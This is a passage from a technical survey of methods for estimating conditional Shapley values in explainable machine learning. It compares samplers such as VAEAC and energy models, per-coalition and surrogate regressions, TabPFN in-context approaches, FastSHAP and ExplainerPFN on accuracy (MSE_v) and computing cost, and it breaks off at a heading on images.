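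An *energy model* assigns a score to every possible input and makes the density proportional to exp(−score). The score can be any function, so the distribution can have any number of peaks. ACE, which Strauss and Oliva proposed in 2021, uses this approach for arbitrary subsets. Turning the scores into probabilities requires dividing exp(−score) by its total over all possible values of the missing features, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Drawing samples also requires an extra procedure, whereas VAEAC needs only one pass through each of two networks.

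Other models train a generator against a second network that is trained to detect the generated values. One of these, GAIN, never uses the hidden values in training. This suits data with many missing values, but Ivanov and colleagues report that, unlike VAEAC, GAIN could not learn to complete a handwritten digit from a single horizontal strip. They also mention methods, related to today's diffusion models, that fill the gaps with noise and refine it in many steps, and note that sampling this way takes a lot of computation.

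### Where the samplers fail

With small training sets, a flexible model can learn relationships that exist only by chance. In one of Olsen and colleagues' simulations, the features were independent, so marginal sampling was correct. With 100 training rows, VAEAC's Shapley values had almost twice the error of the marginal ones. More data reduces the problem, but more features make it worse. With 100 numerical features, VAEAC did not beat the Gaussian method when trained on 5,000 rows, even with masks matched to the coalitions, but it did with 10,000.

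Rare categories cause a similar problem within a large data set. Suppose 20 of 30,000 people are fishermen. When occupation is missing, a small error in the probability of drawing "fisherman" usually has little effect on v(S). When occupation is known to be "fisherman", the sampler has only 20 examples from which to learn the other features. Those rows make up less than 0.1% of the training objective, so a neural network may fill in features typical of people in general. An adversarial random forest may rely on the few leaves that contain a fisherman. If the person's other known values don't occur in any of those leaves, every leaf can get a weight of zero, and the formula for the new weights divides zero by zero.

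Blesch and colleagues warn that draws from a forest with deep trees may vary too little, because the leaves that match the known values can be very small. This is most likely for large coalitions, since few leaves match many known values at once.

Draws with the right mean but too little spread are harmless for a linear model, which needs only the right averages, but they can matter a great deal for other models. Suppose a model approves an application only if x1 is above 2.5, and x2 is known to be 2 in the example with a correlation of 0.9. The correct conditional probability of approval is 5.4%. If the draws have the right mean but half the right standard deviation, the estimate falls below 0.1%. A simple check is to hide values in held-out rows and count how often the true value lies within the middle 90% of the draws. If this happens much less than 90% of the time, the draws are too narrow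 or in the wrong place.

### One sampler for every model trained on the same data

Training these samplers requires the data but not the model being explained. A bank choosing between a logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network can therefore train one sampler and use it to explain all three. It can also save the completed inputs and run all three models on them, so that random differences between draws don't affect the comparison. If the bank later retrains a model, the sampler remains valid as long as the features and the population haven't changed.

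The model also needs training only once. In Olsen and colleagues' largest test, which explained only 100 predictions, training took 79% of the computing time. They note that its share would be close to zero for a million predictions.

Frye and colleagues' procedure depends partly on the explained model. They chose settings such as the size of z by checking how close the estimated v(S) came to that model's predictions on held-out data, so a different model might have led to different settings. Choosing the settings by the likelihood of held-out features would avoid this dependence.

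Several models can share one sampler, but each model still has to run on all the completed inputs. With 1,000 coalitions and K = 250, explaining one prediction takes 250,000 runs. The sampler also has to learn the full distribution of the missing features, including details that don't affect the output of the model being explained.

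## Estimating the conditional average by regression instead of sampling

For each coalition, a Shapley explanation requires only the average prediction over the missing features, not their full distribution. Regression can estimate that average directly from the known features.

### The squared-error identity

Suppose we know only x_S and have to guess the model's output with a single number c. Writing f for f(X) and v for v_cond(S), the expected squared error of the guess is

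E[ (f − c)² | x_S ] = E[ (f − v)² | x_S ] + 2(v − c) E[ f − v | x_S ] + (v − c)²

= Var( f | x_S ) + (v − c)²

The middle term is zero because v is defined as the mean of f given x_S. The variance doesn't depend on c, so the best guess is c = v.

A least-squares regression minimises the squared error averaged over the training rows. If its inputs are the features in S and its target is the explained model's output f(x), its prediction approaches v_cond(S) given enough data and a flexible enough regression.

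Regression also works in the case where the Gaussian sampler failed, with x2 = x1² and a model that returns x1². Regressing the model's output on x2 gives a line with slope 1, which correctly predicts 4 at x2 = 4. This doesn't require estimating that x1 must be −2 or 2.

The loss must be minimised by the mean. Absolute error would give the median instead. In the earlier example, where the model approves 5.4% of applicants with x2 = 2, the median output is 0.

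One can choose between regressions by their squared error on held-out rows. The variance term is the same for all of them, so the one with the lowest expected error is also closest to v(S) on average. The error doesn't show how close that regression is, because the size of the variance term is unknown.

Regression also needs far fewer runs of the explained model, one per training row. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* used 1,000 training rows in its main simulations, so the regression methods ran the model 1,000 times. With 8 features and K = 250, most of the sampling methods needed 15,875,000 runs to explain 250 predictions.

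### A separate regression for each coalition

The most direct approach fits one regression for each coalition S, using only the columns in S to predict f(x). It resembles the retraining option from the first section, except that retraining predicts the real outcome y.

Retraining on the real outcome gives the same answer as averaging the original model's output only if that model, f, is optimal. Suppose the real outcome is x1 but a badly calibrated model returns 2x1. When we know only that x2 = 2, retraining gives 1.8, while the original model's average output is 3.6. Chen and colleagues object that retrained models are unrelated to the original and so are unsatisfying as an explanation of it. Using f(x) as the target largely answers this objection.

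Any type of regression will do, but its form matters. *A Comparative Study* tests five types:

- Linear regression is exactly right when the explained model is linear and the features are normal.
- A generalised additive model adds up a smooth curve for each feature, so it can't represent interactions between features.
- Projection pursuit regression fits smooth curves to weighted sums of features. It can represent a product such as x1x2, which equals (x1 + x2)²/4 − (x1 − x2)²/4.
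- Random forests and boosted trees produce step functions, which suit explained models that are themselves made of trees.

The study recommends a regression similar in form to the explained model. One reason is that when almost all the features are known, v(S) is close to f(x), so the regression must be able to reproduce most of f. A straight line can't do this for the model that returns x1². If x1 = 2 is known, v(S) is 4, but the best line through the data is flat and gives 1.

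A mistake of this kind is easy to miss in the final explanation because the credits always add up correctly. We get v(everyone) from the explained model and v(nobody) from the average prediction, so errors in the regressions affect only how the credit is divided.

As with conditional inference trees, the number of fits grows quickly, from 254 for 8 features to 16,382 for 14, unless one samples the coalitions. Slow regression methods soon become impractical, especially if each regression needs its own tuning.

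### One regression for all coalitions

*Surrogate regression* fits a single model to predict v(S) for every coalition. As in VAEAC, zeros replace the missing values, and each feature has an indicator that is 1 if the feature is missing.

Suppose an applicant is 40 years old, earns $50,000 and has no debt, and the model gives a score of 0.7. With three features there are six coalitions besides the empty and full ones, so this applicant provides six training rows (income is in thousands):

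| Known features | Income | Age | Debt | Income missing | Age missing | Debt missing | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Age | 0 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Debt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Income, age | 50 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Income, debt | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Age, debt | 0 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The first and fifth rows have the same feature values, and only the indicators for age and debt can tell such rows apart.

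The target is 0.7 in all six rows, although the conditional average v(S) differs between coalitions. The regression learns these averages from other applicants. Those who also earn $50,000 have different ages, debts and scores, and the least-squares prediction for "income 50, the rest missing" is the average of their scores.

This method needs only one fit, but the table grows exponentially with the number of features. With 1,000 observations and 8 features, it has 1,000 × 254 = 254,000 rows. With 16 features, it has 65,534,000. Using a random subset of the rows can keep the table manageable, but leaves fewer examples per coalition.

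A single model must also be able to treat the same feature differently in different coalitions. If we add an unrelated third feature to the example where the model returns x1 and x2 is correlated with it at 0.9, the coefficient of x2 should be 0.9 when x1 is missing and 0 when x1 is known. Separate linear regressions recover both values, but a linear surrogate has only one coefficient for x2, and the best single value is about 0.66. At x1 = x2 = 2, the surrogate predicts 1.3 instead of 1.8 when only x2 is known, and 2.9 instead of 2 when both are known. The indicators don't help because in a linear model they can only shift the prediction up or down. Trees and neural networks can learn different rules for different coalitions.

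Neural networks also avoid storing the full table, because one can draw new random coalitions at every training step. *A Comparative Study* tests two such networks. The older design draws coalitions in proportion to their Shapley weights, replaces missing features with a value that never occurs in the data, and has no indicators. The study's own design replaces missing features with zeros, includes indicators, and hides each feature with probability 1/2. It also adds a copy of every row with the opposite features hidden, to make training more stable. With 8 features, this sampling still covers all coalition sizes reasonably well, unlike in the earlier case with 50 features.

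### Training the explained model on incomplete inputs

Another option is to train the explained model itself to accept incomplete inputs, by hiding random features of each row and having it predict the outcome from the rest. A single network then learns to predict from every coalition, and v(S) is its output when given only the features in S. Each coalition needs one run of the model, and there is no second model to fit.

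As Chen and colleagues point out, this requires training the model differently, so it can't explain an existing model. An auditor, for example, could not use it on a bank's current system. The bank might also hesitate to adopt it, since a model trained to predict from every possible set of features may become less accurate on complete applications. A model that accepts missing values doesn't necessarily estimate the conditional average. XGBoost can process a row with blanks, but if its training data had few blanks, its output for that row may not be close to this average.

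### Fitting each coalition in context

Most deep learning models used to be impractical for separate regression because training thousands of networks takes too long. Olsen and Christensen avoid this training by using *TabPFN*, a tabular foundation model, which is a network that has already learned to make predictions from tables in general. It is a transformer, the type of neural network used for language models, and its developers pre-trained it on more than 100 million synthetic data sets.

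On each synthetic data set, TabPFN was trained to predict the targets of some rows from the other rows and their targets. To use it on a new table, we give it training rows with their targets and new rows without targets, and it predicts the missing targets in a single pass. The training rows serve as context, and the network's weights don't change. This is called *in-context learning*.

To estimate v(S), one proceeds as follows:

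1. Run the explained model on the training rows and record its outputs.
2. Keep only the columns in S, and give these to TabPFN as context with the recorded outputs as targets.
3. Add the known values of the inputs to be explained, and take TabPFN's predictions for them as v(S).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the columns of the next coalition.

Using TabPFN this way is separate regression without training or tuning. One pass can handle many inputs because they all share the same context. By default, TabPFN averages eight passes with slightly altered inputs, but Olsen and Christensen found little benefit over a single pass in their simulations. TabPFN still has to run for every coalition and process all the training rows again each time. In Olsen and Christensen's tests on real data, this approach was the most accurate on three of five data sets.

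TabPFN also accepts missing values, which suggests a shortcut that Olsen and Christensen call the direct approach. It gives the model the complete training rows as context just once, then marks the features outside S as missing in the inputs to be explained. This worked badly with every version of TabPFN they tried.

They think this happens because the synthetic pre-training data contained few tables with entire columns missing. Another difficulty is that the context contains no example of the task. In the two-feature example, the target equals x1 in every context row. To answer correctly for an input with x1 missing and x2 = 2, the network would have to work out how x1 depends on x2 and average over the likely values of x1. If it treated a missing value as an average one, it would return 0, which is the marginal answer.

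Results improved considerably when they put missing values into the context as well. This *augmented* approach takes L training rows for each coalition, hides the features outside it and combines everything into one context. TabPFN 2.5 normally accepts up to 50,000 rows, so L is 50,000 / (2^M − 2). They also tried a separate context for each coalition size, which allows more rows per coalition:

| Features | Rows per coalition, single context | Rows per coalition of middle size, one context per size |
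|---|---|---|
| 8 | 197 | 714 |
| 10 | 49 | 198 |
| 14 | 3 | 15 |

One context per size gave better results than a single context, but separate regression was still more accurate overall. With 14 features, even 15 rows per coalition is very few, although the network can learn from the rows of similar coalitions too.

The improvement is consistent with Olsen and Christensen's explanation but doesn't confirm it, since examples in the context would help regardless of what the pre-training data contained. A direct test would be to pre-train or fine-tune TabPFN on tables with whole columns missing, which they suggest as future work. This training would be needed only once, and if it succeeded, one context of complete rows might serve for every coalition. A larger context might also help, and the enterprise version accepts up to a million rows, but every prediction takes longer as the context grows.

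### Networks that output the Shapley values

All these methods must still estimate v(S) for many coalitions and combine the results for each new prediction. *FastSHAP* trains a second network, the explainer, to output all M Shapley values in one pass. Chen and colleagues classify it as a conditional method that combines a surrogate with weighted least squares.

KernelSHAP solves its weighted regression problem again for every input. FastSHAP instead trains the explainer, h, on many inputs, using the average over random coalitions of

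[ v(S) − v(nobody) − Σ_{j in S} h_j(x) ]²

Training uses a surrogate regression to estimate v(S), samples coalitions according to KernelSHAP's weights, and does not require known Shapley values. The features' credits must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Dividing any shortfall equally among the features can ensure this.

In the two-feature example with both inputs equal to 2, v is 2 if only x1 is known and 1.8 if only x2 is known, so the loss is proportional to (2 − h_1)² + (1.8 − h_2)². Since the two credits must add up to 2, the loss is lowest when 2 − h_1 equals 1.8 − h_2. This gives h_1 = 1.1 and h_2 = 0.9, the conditional Shapley values from the first section.

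A version for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, treats each patch as a feature. The saving is especially useful there because an image can have hundreds of patches, which form far too many coalitions to evaluate one by one.

The drawback is that error can now come from two sources. The surrogate may estimate v(S) wrongly, and the explainer may not reproduce the Shapley values that the surrogate implies. With KernelSHAP, sampling more coalitions can reduce the noise in an explanation. But running a trained explainer again gives the same answer, so someone who doubts it has to train further or use a slower method.

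### Explanations without access to the model

A person refused a loan usually can't run the lender's model. For cases like this, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, try to estimate Shapley values from only a table of inputs and the model's predictions. Their network adapts TabPFN to predict these values instead of outcomes.

ExplainerPFN learned entirely from synthetic data. Each training task consisted of a table generated from a random causal graph, a small neural network trained to predict a yes-or-no outcome, and the SHAP values calculated for that network. ExplainerPFN learned to predict these values from the network's inputs and predictions alone. Its raw outputs may not add up correctly, so a final step adjusts their average, spread and sum. The spread adjustment assumes that the features are independent.

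Fonseca and Stoyanovich compared the results with the exact SHAP values of random forests on 11 real data sets. The correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a median of 0.44. An ordinary TabPFN regression given ten correct explanations from the same model did better on seven of the 11. ExplainerPFN's estimates often had the right direction for a feature's effect but the wrong size, and they became less accurate as the number of features grew. On health insurance data from Alabama, with only four features, the correlation was 0.32, and ExplainerPFN overestimated the effect of age.

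The ExplainerPFN paper explains that the problem has no unique solution, because models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values. ExplainerPFN therefore estimates the credits most typical of the models in its training data. This ambiguity applies only to marginal Shapley values. Models that agree on all real data have the same conditional Shapley values, as the earlier example of x1 and 10x1 − 9x2 showed.

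Separate regression also needs only the explained model's predictions for a table of inputs. Someone with the data that ExplainerPFN requires could therefore estimate conditional values with TabPFN, one coalition at a time, without access to the model. Fonseca and Stoyanovich write that existing explainers can't be applied at all without that access, but this is true only of methods that have to run the model on new inputs. ExplainerPFN's remaining advantage is that it doesn't have to go through the coalitions.

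It is also unclear whether ExplainerPFN predicts conditional or marginal Shapley values. The paper defines Shapley values with conditional averages but describes the training targets only as SHAP values, which most software calculates by marginal sampling. If the targets are marginal, a low correlation with them is weak evidence of how well conditional values could be recovered from the same data.

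### No filled-in inputs, and a new fit for every model

One can inspect the inputs that a sampler fills in. If it gives a 19-year-old student thirty years of work experience and a large mortgage, anyone familiar with the data can see that something is wrong. A regression returns only a number, such as 0.43, which is hard to judge without knowing the right answer. Held-out error can show that one regression is worse than another, but not which relationship between the features it has missed.

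Samples also show how much the prediction varies. An average score of 0.5 may mean that every plausible applicant scores about 0.5, or that half score 0 and half score 1. A regression for the average can't distinguish these cases. It can also give impossible values, such as a negative probability from a linear regression. An average of the model's outputs always stays within their range.

Regression estimates are also specific to one explained model. The bank that could explain three models with one sampler would need three surrogates or three sets of separate regressions. TabPFN avoids the retraining, but it still has to process every coalition again for each model, using that model's outputs as targets.

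If the bank updates its model but keeps the old surrogate, the explanations will be wrong without any obvious sign. The software takes v(everyone) from the new model, so the credits still add up to the new prediction, but how they are split among the features reflects the old model.

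## Measured accuracy and computing cost on tabular data

Researchers test estimators of v_cond in two ways. In simulations they generate the data, so they know every conditional distribution and can calculate the correct Shapley values. With real data nobody knows the correct values, so they use a score called MSE_v, which requires only the explained model's predictions.

### The two tests

Simulation studies usually measure accuracy by the mean absolute error, which is the absolute difference between the estimated and true Shapley values, averaged over features and test cases. It is easy to interpret because it has the same unit as the prediction. But researchers can use it only with distributions they know how to condition exactly. They usually choose the normal distribution, which favours methods that assume normal data.

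MSE_v, which Frye and colleagues proposed, compares each estimate of v(S) with the full prediction:

MSE_v = average over coalitions S and test cases x of [ f(x) − v̂(S, x) ]²

Here v̂(S, x) is the estimate of v(S) for case x. This may look like the wrong target, since v(S) isn't supposed to equal f(x). But the squared-error identity from the previous section splits the score into two parts:

MSE_v = average of Var( f | x_S ) + average of [ v(S, x) − v̂(S, x) ]²

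The variance measures how much the prediction still varies when one knows only the features in S. It is the same for every estimator, and no estimator can score below it. The rest of the score is the estimator's own error, so the difference between two estimators' scores is the difference between their errors, apart from chance variation in the test cases.

For most data sets the floor is unknown. Frye and colleagues could estimate it for their drug-use survey, because its ten yes-or-no features let them find respondents whose answers matched. The floor was 0.0436, and subtracting it from each score gives the estimator's own error:

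| Estimator | MSE_v | Own error | Typical error in v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate regression | 0.0441 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| Generative model | 0.0536 | 0.0100 | 0.10 |
| Marginal sampling | 0.0634 | 0.0198 | 0.14 |

The last column is the square root of the own error, which puts it on the scale of the predicted probability. Compared with marginal sampling, the generative model removes half of the avoidable error and surrogate regression removes about 97% of it, although the generative model's raw score is only 15% better. The figure of 0.0005 is less certain than it looks because the floor is itself an estimate, and few respondents match when most of the answers are known.

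Frye and colleagues had no floor for their other data sets, but the scores still put limits on the errors:

| Data | Marginal sampling | Generative model | Surrogate regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The floor can't be higher than the lowest score, so marginal sampling's own error on the census data is at least 0.0344 − 0.0250 = 0.0094. The generative model removed at most 47% of that error. On the abalone data, marginal sampling's own error is at least 0.0447, which means a typical error of at least 0.21 in a predicted probability.

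Frye and colleagues trained each estimator ten times. The scores had standard deviations of 0.0005 to 0.0009 for the generative model and at most 0.0002 for the regression, so variation between training runs doesn't explain the ranking. The regression also needed roughly a tenth as many evaluations of the explained model to reach the same precision.

The regression does best, as expected, because it is trained to minimise this score. The score is still a fair measure, since it is lowest when the estimate equals v_cond. But the generative model in this comparison was the simple kind that compresses all the known features into a small latent variable, so the table is not evidence against samplers in general.

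Drawing a limited number of samples adds little to MSE_v. A perfect sampler that averages K draws has an expected score of 1 + 1/K times the floor, which is 0.4% above the floor at K = 250. Any larger excess has to come from drawing from the wrong distribution.

Scores are comparable only for the same data, explained model and weighting of coalitions. Frye and colleagues draw coalitions with the Shapley weights, whereas the studies below count all coalitions equally, except the empty and full ones. With 14 features, coalitions of five to nine features make up 82% of those counted, but the Shapley formula gives these sizes only 36% of the weight. Equal counting can therefore give too good a score to an estimator that does badly when only a few features are known.

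### How errors in v(S) affect the Shapley values

Suppose every estimate of v(S) is within e of the correct value. Each difference v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) uses two estimates, so it is wrong by at most 2e. The Shapley value of feature j is a weighted average of these differences, so it is also wrong by at most 2e.

The limit is slightly lower if v(nobody) and v(everyone) are exact, because two of the differences then contain only one estimate each. Each of those differences has a weight of 1/M, so the limit falls to 2e(1 − 1/M), or 1.75e with eight features.

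An estimator would reach this limit only if it were too high by e for every coalition that contains j and too low by e for every coalition that doesn't. Errors usually cancel partly. They cancel completely if the estimates are too high by the same amount for all coalitions of a given size, even if that amount differs between sizes. Independent random errors mostly cancel too. With ten features and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each v(S), the error in a Shapley value has a standard deviation of about 0.016.

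Marginal sampling benefits less from this because it ignores the same relationships between features across coalitions. In the two-feature example from the first section, it gives 0 instead of 1.8 for one coalition, so each Shapley value is off by 0.9.

Two estimators with the same MSE_v can differ in how accurate their Shapley values are. Olsen and Christensen cite simulations in which MSE_v correlated strongly with the error in the Shapley values, so it is a reasonable way to rank estimators, but it doesn't measure the error in a particular applicant's explanation.

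### Simulations with known Shapley values

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* tests about 20 estimators on artificial data with eight normally distributed features. Neighbouring features have a correlation of ρ, features two places apart have a correlation of ρ², and so on, with ρ set to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. When ρ = 0.9, even the first and last features have a correlation of 0.48.

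For each level of dependence, the researchers trained a model on 1,000 rows and explained its predictions for 250 others. They calculated the true Shapley values by drawing a very large number of samples, such as 10,000 per coalition, from the known conditional distributions. They did this for seven target functions, from a simple weighted sum to functions with curves and interactions. One of the harder ones is

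f(x) = β_0 + Σ β_j cos(x_j) + γ_1 g(x_1, x_2) + γ_2 g(x_3, x_4), with g(a, b) = ab + ab² + ba²

The explained model had the same form as the target function in each case, so it could learn the function well.

When features are independent, marginal sampling is correct, and it was among the most accurate methods in several of the experiments. Conditional inference trees, which rarely split in this case, did slightly better.

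With dependent features, the most accurate method depended on the model being explained. When the model was a weighted sum of the features, separate linear regressions were the most accurate because v(S) is exactly linear in the known features. When the model had interactions, linear regression did badly, and the methods that assume a distribution (Gaussian, copula and generalised hyperbolic) were clearly the most accurate.

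For the nonlinear models, VAEAC and the conditional inference trees ranked second at ρ = 0.3 and in most cases at 0.5. At 0.9, separate projection pursuit regressions were more accurate than both, probably because strongly correlated features leave less of the prediction unexplained, so the regression has less noise to average out. In the two-feature example, the variance of x1 given x2 is 0.91 at a correlation of 0.3 and 0.19 at 0.9.

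Surrogate regressions were among the least accurate methods in the simplest experiment, and they usually trailed the best separate regressions. This seems to contradict Frye and colleagues, whose surrogate beat their generative model on every data set, but they compared it only with that model. Their census data also had 49,000 people, whereas in the simulations a surrogate had to learn 254 averages from 1,000 rows.

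The amount of data also affected the ranking. With 100 training rows, marginal sampling ranked higher because the other methods had too little data to learn the dependence between features well. With 5,000 or 20,000 rows, it ranked lower, and separate regressions with smooth curves improved. The Gaussian and copula methods still outperformed these regressions in most experiments.

Those two methods did well partly because the features really were normally distributed. When Olsen and Christensen replaced the normal distribution with a Burr distribution, the methods that assume a particular distribution became notably less accurate. They recommend such a method only to someone who can specify the distribution almost correctly, and otherwise a generative method or a regression similar in form to the explained model. They had helped to develop several of the methods they tested, including VAEAC,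 but the results don't show any obvious favouritism.

Olsen and Christensen later added TabPFN to the experiment with the function above. It was the most accurate regression method, both with a separate fit for each coalition and as a surrogate, but the Gaussian and copula methods were still more accurate. VAEAC and the conditional inference trees were more accurate than TabPFN with independent features, about as accurate at ρ = 0.3, and less accurate at 0.5 and 0.9. TabPFN was less accurate when the explained model was a random forest, whose output changes in steps.

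### Results on five real data sets

Olsen and Christensen also compared TabPFN with the earlier methods on five real data sets, using the same explained models and the same training and test splits as the earlier comparison. Two of the five are versions of the abalone data, one with the animal's sex as a feature and one without. For abalone, the table below gives the version that includes sex. The correlations are averages of absolute values and leave out categorical features.

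| Data | Features | Average correlation | Training rows | Cases explained | Explained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 8 | 0.89 | 3,133 | 1,044 | Projection pursuit regression |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.35 | 332 | 110 | Partial least squares (linear) |
| Wine | 11 | 0.20 | 1,349 | 250 | Random forest |
| Adult (census) | 14 | 0.06 | 30,000 | 162 | Boosted trees |

The table below gives MSE_v scores for some of the main methods. All the regressions use a separate fit for each coalition. Ranges for tree-based regression cover both kinds, and ranges for TabPFN cover all its versions and settings.

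| Method | Abalone | Diabetes | Wine | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| VAEAC | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Linear regression | 1.581 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
| Projection pursuit regression | 1.185 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Random forests and boosted trees | 1.213–1.259 | 0.135–0.143 | 0.071–0.082 | 0.026–0.027 |
| TabPFN | 1.142–1.148 | 0.125–0.126 | 0.129–0.145 | 0.029–0.030 |

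On the Abalone dataset, marginal sampling did very badly. Its own error is at least 9.144 − 1.142 = 8.0, so it typically misses v(S) by at least 2.8 units, and one unit is about a year of the animal's life. TabPFN had the best score, 1.142, which is about 3% below VAEAC's. How much more accurate TabPFN is can't be determined from the scores, because the floor is unknown. If the floor were 1.13, VAEAC's own error would be about four times TabPFN's, but if it were 0.5, the two errors would be nearly equal.

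Olsen and Christensen report that the running time fell from roughly 12 hours with VAEAC to 4 minutes with TabPFN, but they caution that the times aren't directly comparable because TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the older methods on an ordinary processor. VAEAC's time is also easy to beat. Projection pursuit regression scored 1.185, almost the same as VAEAC, and took under four minutes without a graphics card.

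On the diabetes data, TabPFN again had the best score, but almost every conditional method did about equally well. The explained model is linear, and separate linear regressions scored 0.126 in about two seconds. TabPFN took 4 to 14 minutes to reach 0.125 or 0.126. A difference of 0.001 means little because the test included only 110 patients.

**Wine.** TabPFN did much worse on the wine data than Olsen and Christensen's summary suggests. They write that where TabPFN isn't the best, it is "only marginally worse than the best method". One version of it scored 0.145, the same as marginal sampling, and the best version scored 0.129, while separate random forests reached 0.071. The floor is therefore no higher than 0.071, and even the best version of TabPFN removed at most 22% of marginal sampling's avoidable error.

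Olsen and Christensen attribute this to the explained model, a random forest, which a regression made of trees matches better. That can't be the whole explanation, because separate generalised additive models, which fit smooth curves and ignore interactions, scored 0.124. The Gaussian and copula methods did better still, at 0.118 and 0.107, although sampling methods have the advantage of running the forest itself instead of having to imitate its stepped output.

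The two best TabPFN results on the wine data, 0.129 and 0.130, came from a version that its developers had also trained on real data sets. The other versions scored between 0.142 and 0.145. Olsen and Christensen acknowledge that this training may have included some of their test data. They expect any effect to be minor, because the network would have learned to predict the real outcomes and not the outputs of the explained forest. But those outputs are predictions of the real outcomes, so some benefit is possible.

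**Adult.** Olsen and Christensen's summary fits this data set better. TabPFN scored 0.029 or 0.030, compared with 0.026 or 0.027 for VAEAC and the tree-based regressions. They report a computing time of three days for TabPFN, compared with 35 days. Using one pass per coalition instead of the usual eight cut this to about 11 hours and changed the score by at most 0.001.

The Adult results also show why average correlation is a poor guide to whether marginal sampling is good enough. The numerical features have an average correlation of only 0.06, but marginal sampling's own error is at least 0.014, so its typical error in v(S) is about 0.12 or more. The average leaves out categorical features, such as marital status and occupation, and doesn't measure nonlinear relationships.

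TabPFN was not worth using as a surrogate in these tests. The best variant, with one context for each coalition size, scored 1.175 on the abalone data, better than every method except separate TabPFN. But it took more than two and a half hours, compared with about four minutes for separate TabPFN. The direct approach, which marks features as missing without showing the network any examples of this, was worse than marginal sampling on the diabetes, wine and Adult data. On the diabetes data it scored above 0.4, more than twice marginal sampling's 0.196.

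### What takes the computing time

*A Comparative Study* also measured how long each method took to explain 250 predictions in the experiment with the function above, at ρ = 0.5. The times are for a laptop processor:

| Method | Training | Drawing samples | Estimating v(S) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 5 s | 20 s | 35 min | 36 min |
| Kernel weights | 4 s | 19 s | 9 min | 9 min |
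| Gaussian | 0 s | 1 min 23 s | 36 min | 37 min |
| Conditional inference trees | 3 s | 3 min 47 s | 11 min | 14 min |
| VAEAC | 56 s | 3 min 8 s | 35 min | 39 min |
| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1 min 39 s | None | 0.3 s | 1 min 40 s |
| Separate random forests | 59 min | None | 5 s | 59 min |
| Surrogate neural network | 7 h 32 min | None | 2 s | 7 h 32 min |

Conditional sampling with the Gaussian method or VAEAC took only a few minutes longer than marginal sampling. For both kinds of sampling, running the explained model on the completed inputs took most of the time. The kernel method and the conditional inference trees were faster because they reuse training rows. They can run the model once on each distinct row and weight the result, instead of running it for all 250 draws.

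Regression spends nearly all its time on training. Once trained, the projection pursuit regressions explained all 250 cases in under half a second, while the Gaussian method needed almost nine seconds for each case. The study reports a speedup of about 4,440 times, excluding training. With training included, regression was still about 22 times faster for 250 cases, but the Gaussian method would have been faster for a single case.

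The surrogate network was slow mainly because the researchers trained it many times to choose its settings. Using default settings would have made it about nine times faster but somewhat less accurate.

For a sampling method, the number of model runs is the number of cases × the number of coalitions × K. The Adult test explained 162 people with 14 features, which means 16,384 coalitions. Taking K = 250 as an illustration,

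162 × 16,384 × 250 ≈ 660 million runs

This is about 4.1 million runs per person. How long they take depends on the explained model. The comparative study timed several models on the 15,875,000 runs that its eight-feature experiments required, and the last column below scales those times up to 660 million runs:

| Explained model | 15,875,000 runs | 660 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 3 seconds | 2 minutes |
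| Projection pursuit regression | 30 seconds | 21 minutes |
| Generalised additive model with interactions | 35 minutes | 1 day |
| Random forest | 40 minutes | 28 hours |

These figures are rough, since a model with 14 features may take longer to run than one with eight. Even for slow models, 14 features are manageable if there is no hurry. But each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions, so explaining the same 162 people with 20 features would take 42 billion runs, or about 75 days for the random forest.

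TabPFN avoids these runs, but it has to process the training data again for every coalition. It took 11 hours on the Adult data, or about 2.4 seconds per coalition. At that rate, data with 20 features would take 29 days. Most of the computation in each pass is spent on the 30,000 training rows, so explaining the prediction for one person would take almost as long as explaining the predictions for 162.

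### Sampling the coalitions

The usual remedy is to sample the coalitions, as KernelSHAP does, so that computing time depends on the sample size instead of doubling with each added feature. With 2,000 coalitions, the Adult calculation would take 81 million runs instead of 660 million. With TabPFN, that would reduce the time from 11 hours to about 80 minutes.

Sampling coalitions adds random error to the Shapley values, and the sample size needed depends on how much the features interact. This error is easier to deal with than the error from a poor estimate of v(S), because adding coalitions reduces it and repeating the calculation with a different sample shows how large it is. The error from a poorly estimated conditional distribution stays much the same in every run, so repeating the calculation doesn't reveal it.

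Both of these comparisons used every coalition, which restricted them to at most 14 features. Real tables often have far more features, and the rankings might change there. For example, separate regression has to train a new model for each sampled coalition, while VAEAC can generate samples for a new coalition without further training.

### Software

The *shapr* package is the most direct way to use many of these estimators. Its developers include Olsen and Jullum, who both worked on the comparative study, and the study used the package for some of the sampling methods. Olsen and Jullum report that *shapr*'s refinements to KernelSHAP reduce the number of coalitions needed for the same accuracy by 5% to 50%. With that reduction, 1,000 to 1,900 coalitions could replace a sample of 2,000, and the Adult calculation at K = 250 would take 41 to 77 million runs instead of 81 million.

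The *shapiq* library has a tool for explaining TabPFN's predictions. According to shapiq's *Explaining TabPFN*, for each coalition the tool removes the missing columns from both the training data and the case being explained, then has TabPFN predict again from the remaining columns. It doesn't fill in any values, so there are no splices. The documentation's example uses a budget of 50.

This resembles Olsen and Christensen's method but uses different targets. Olsen and Christensen give TabPFN the outputs of the explained model, which can be of any type, and so estimate v_cond for that model. The tool in shapiq gives TabPFN the real outcomes, because TabPFN is the model being explained. This is the retraining option from the first section, so the result matches v_cond only if TabPFN's predictions are optimal. It takes little compute here because TabPFN needs no training.

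## Images: filling in hidden pixels

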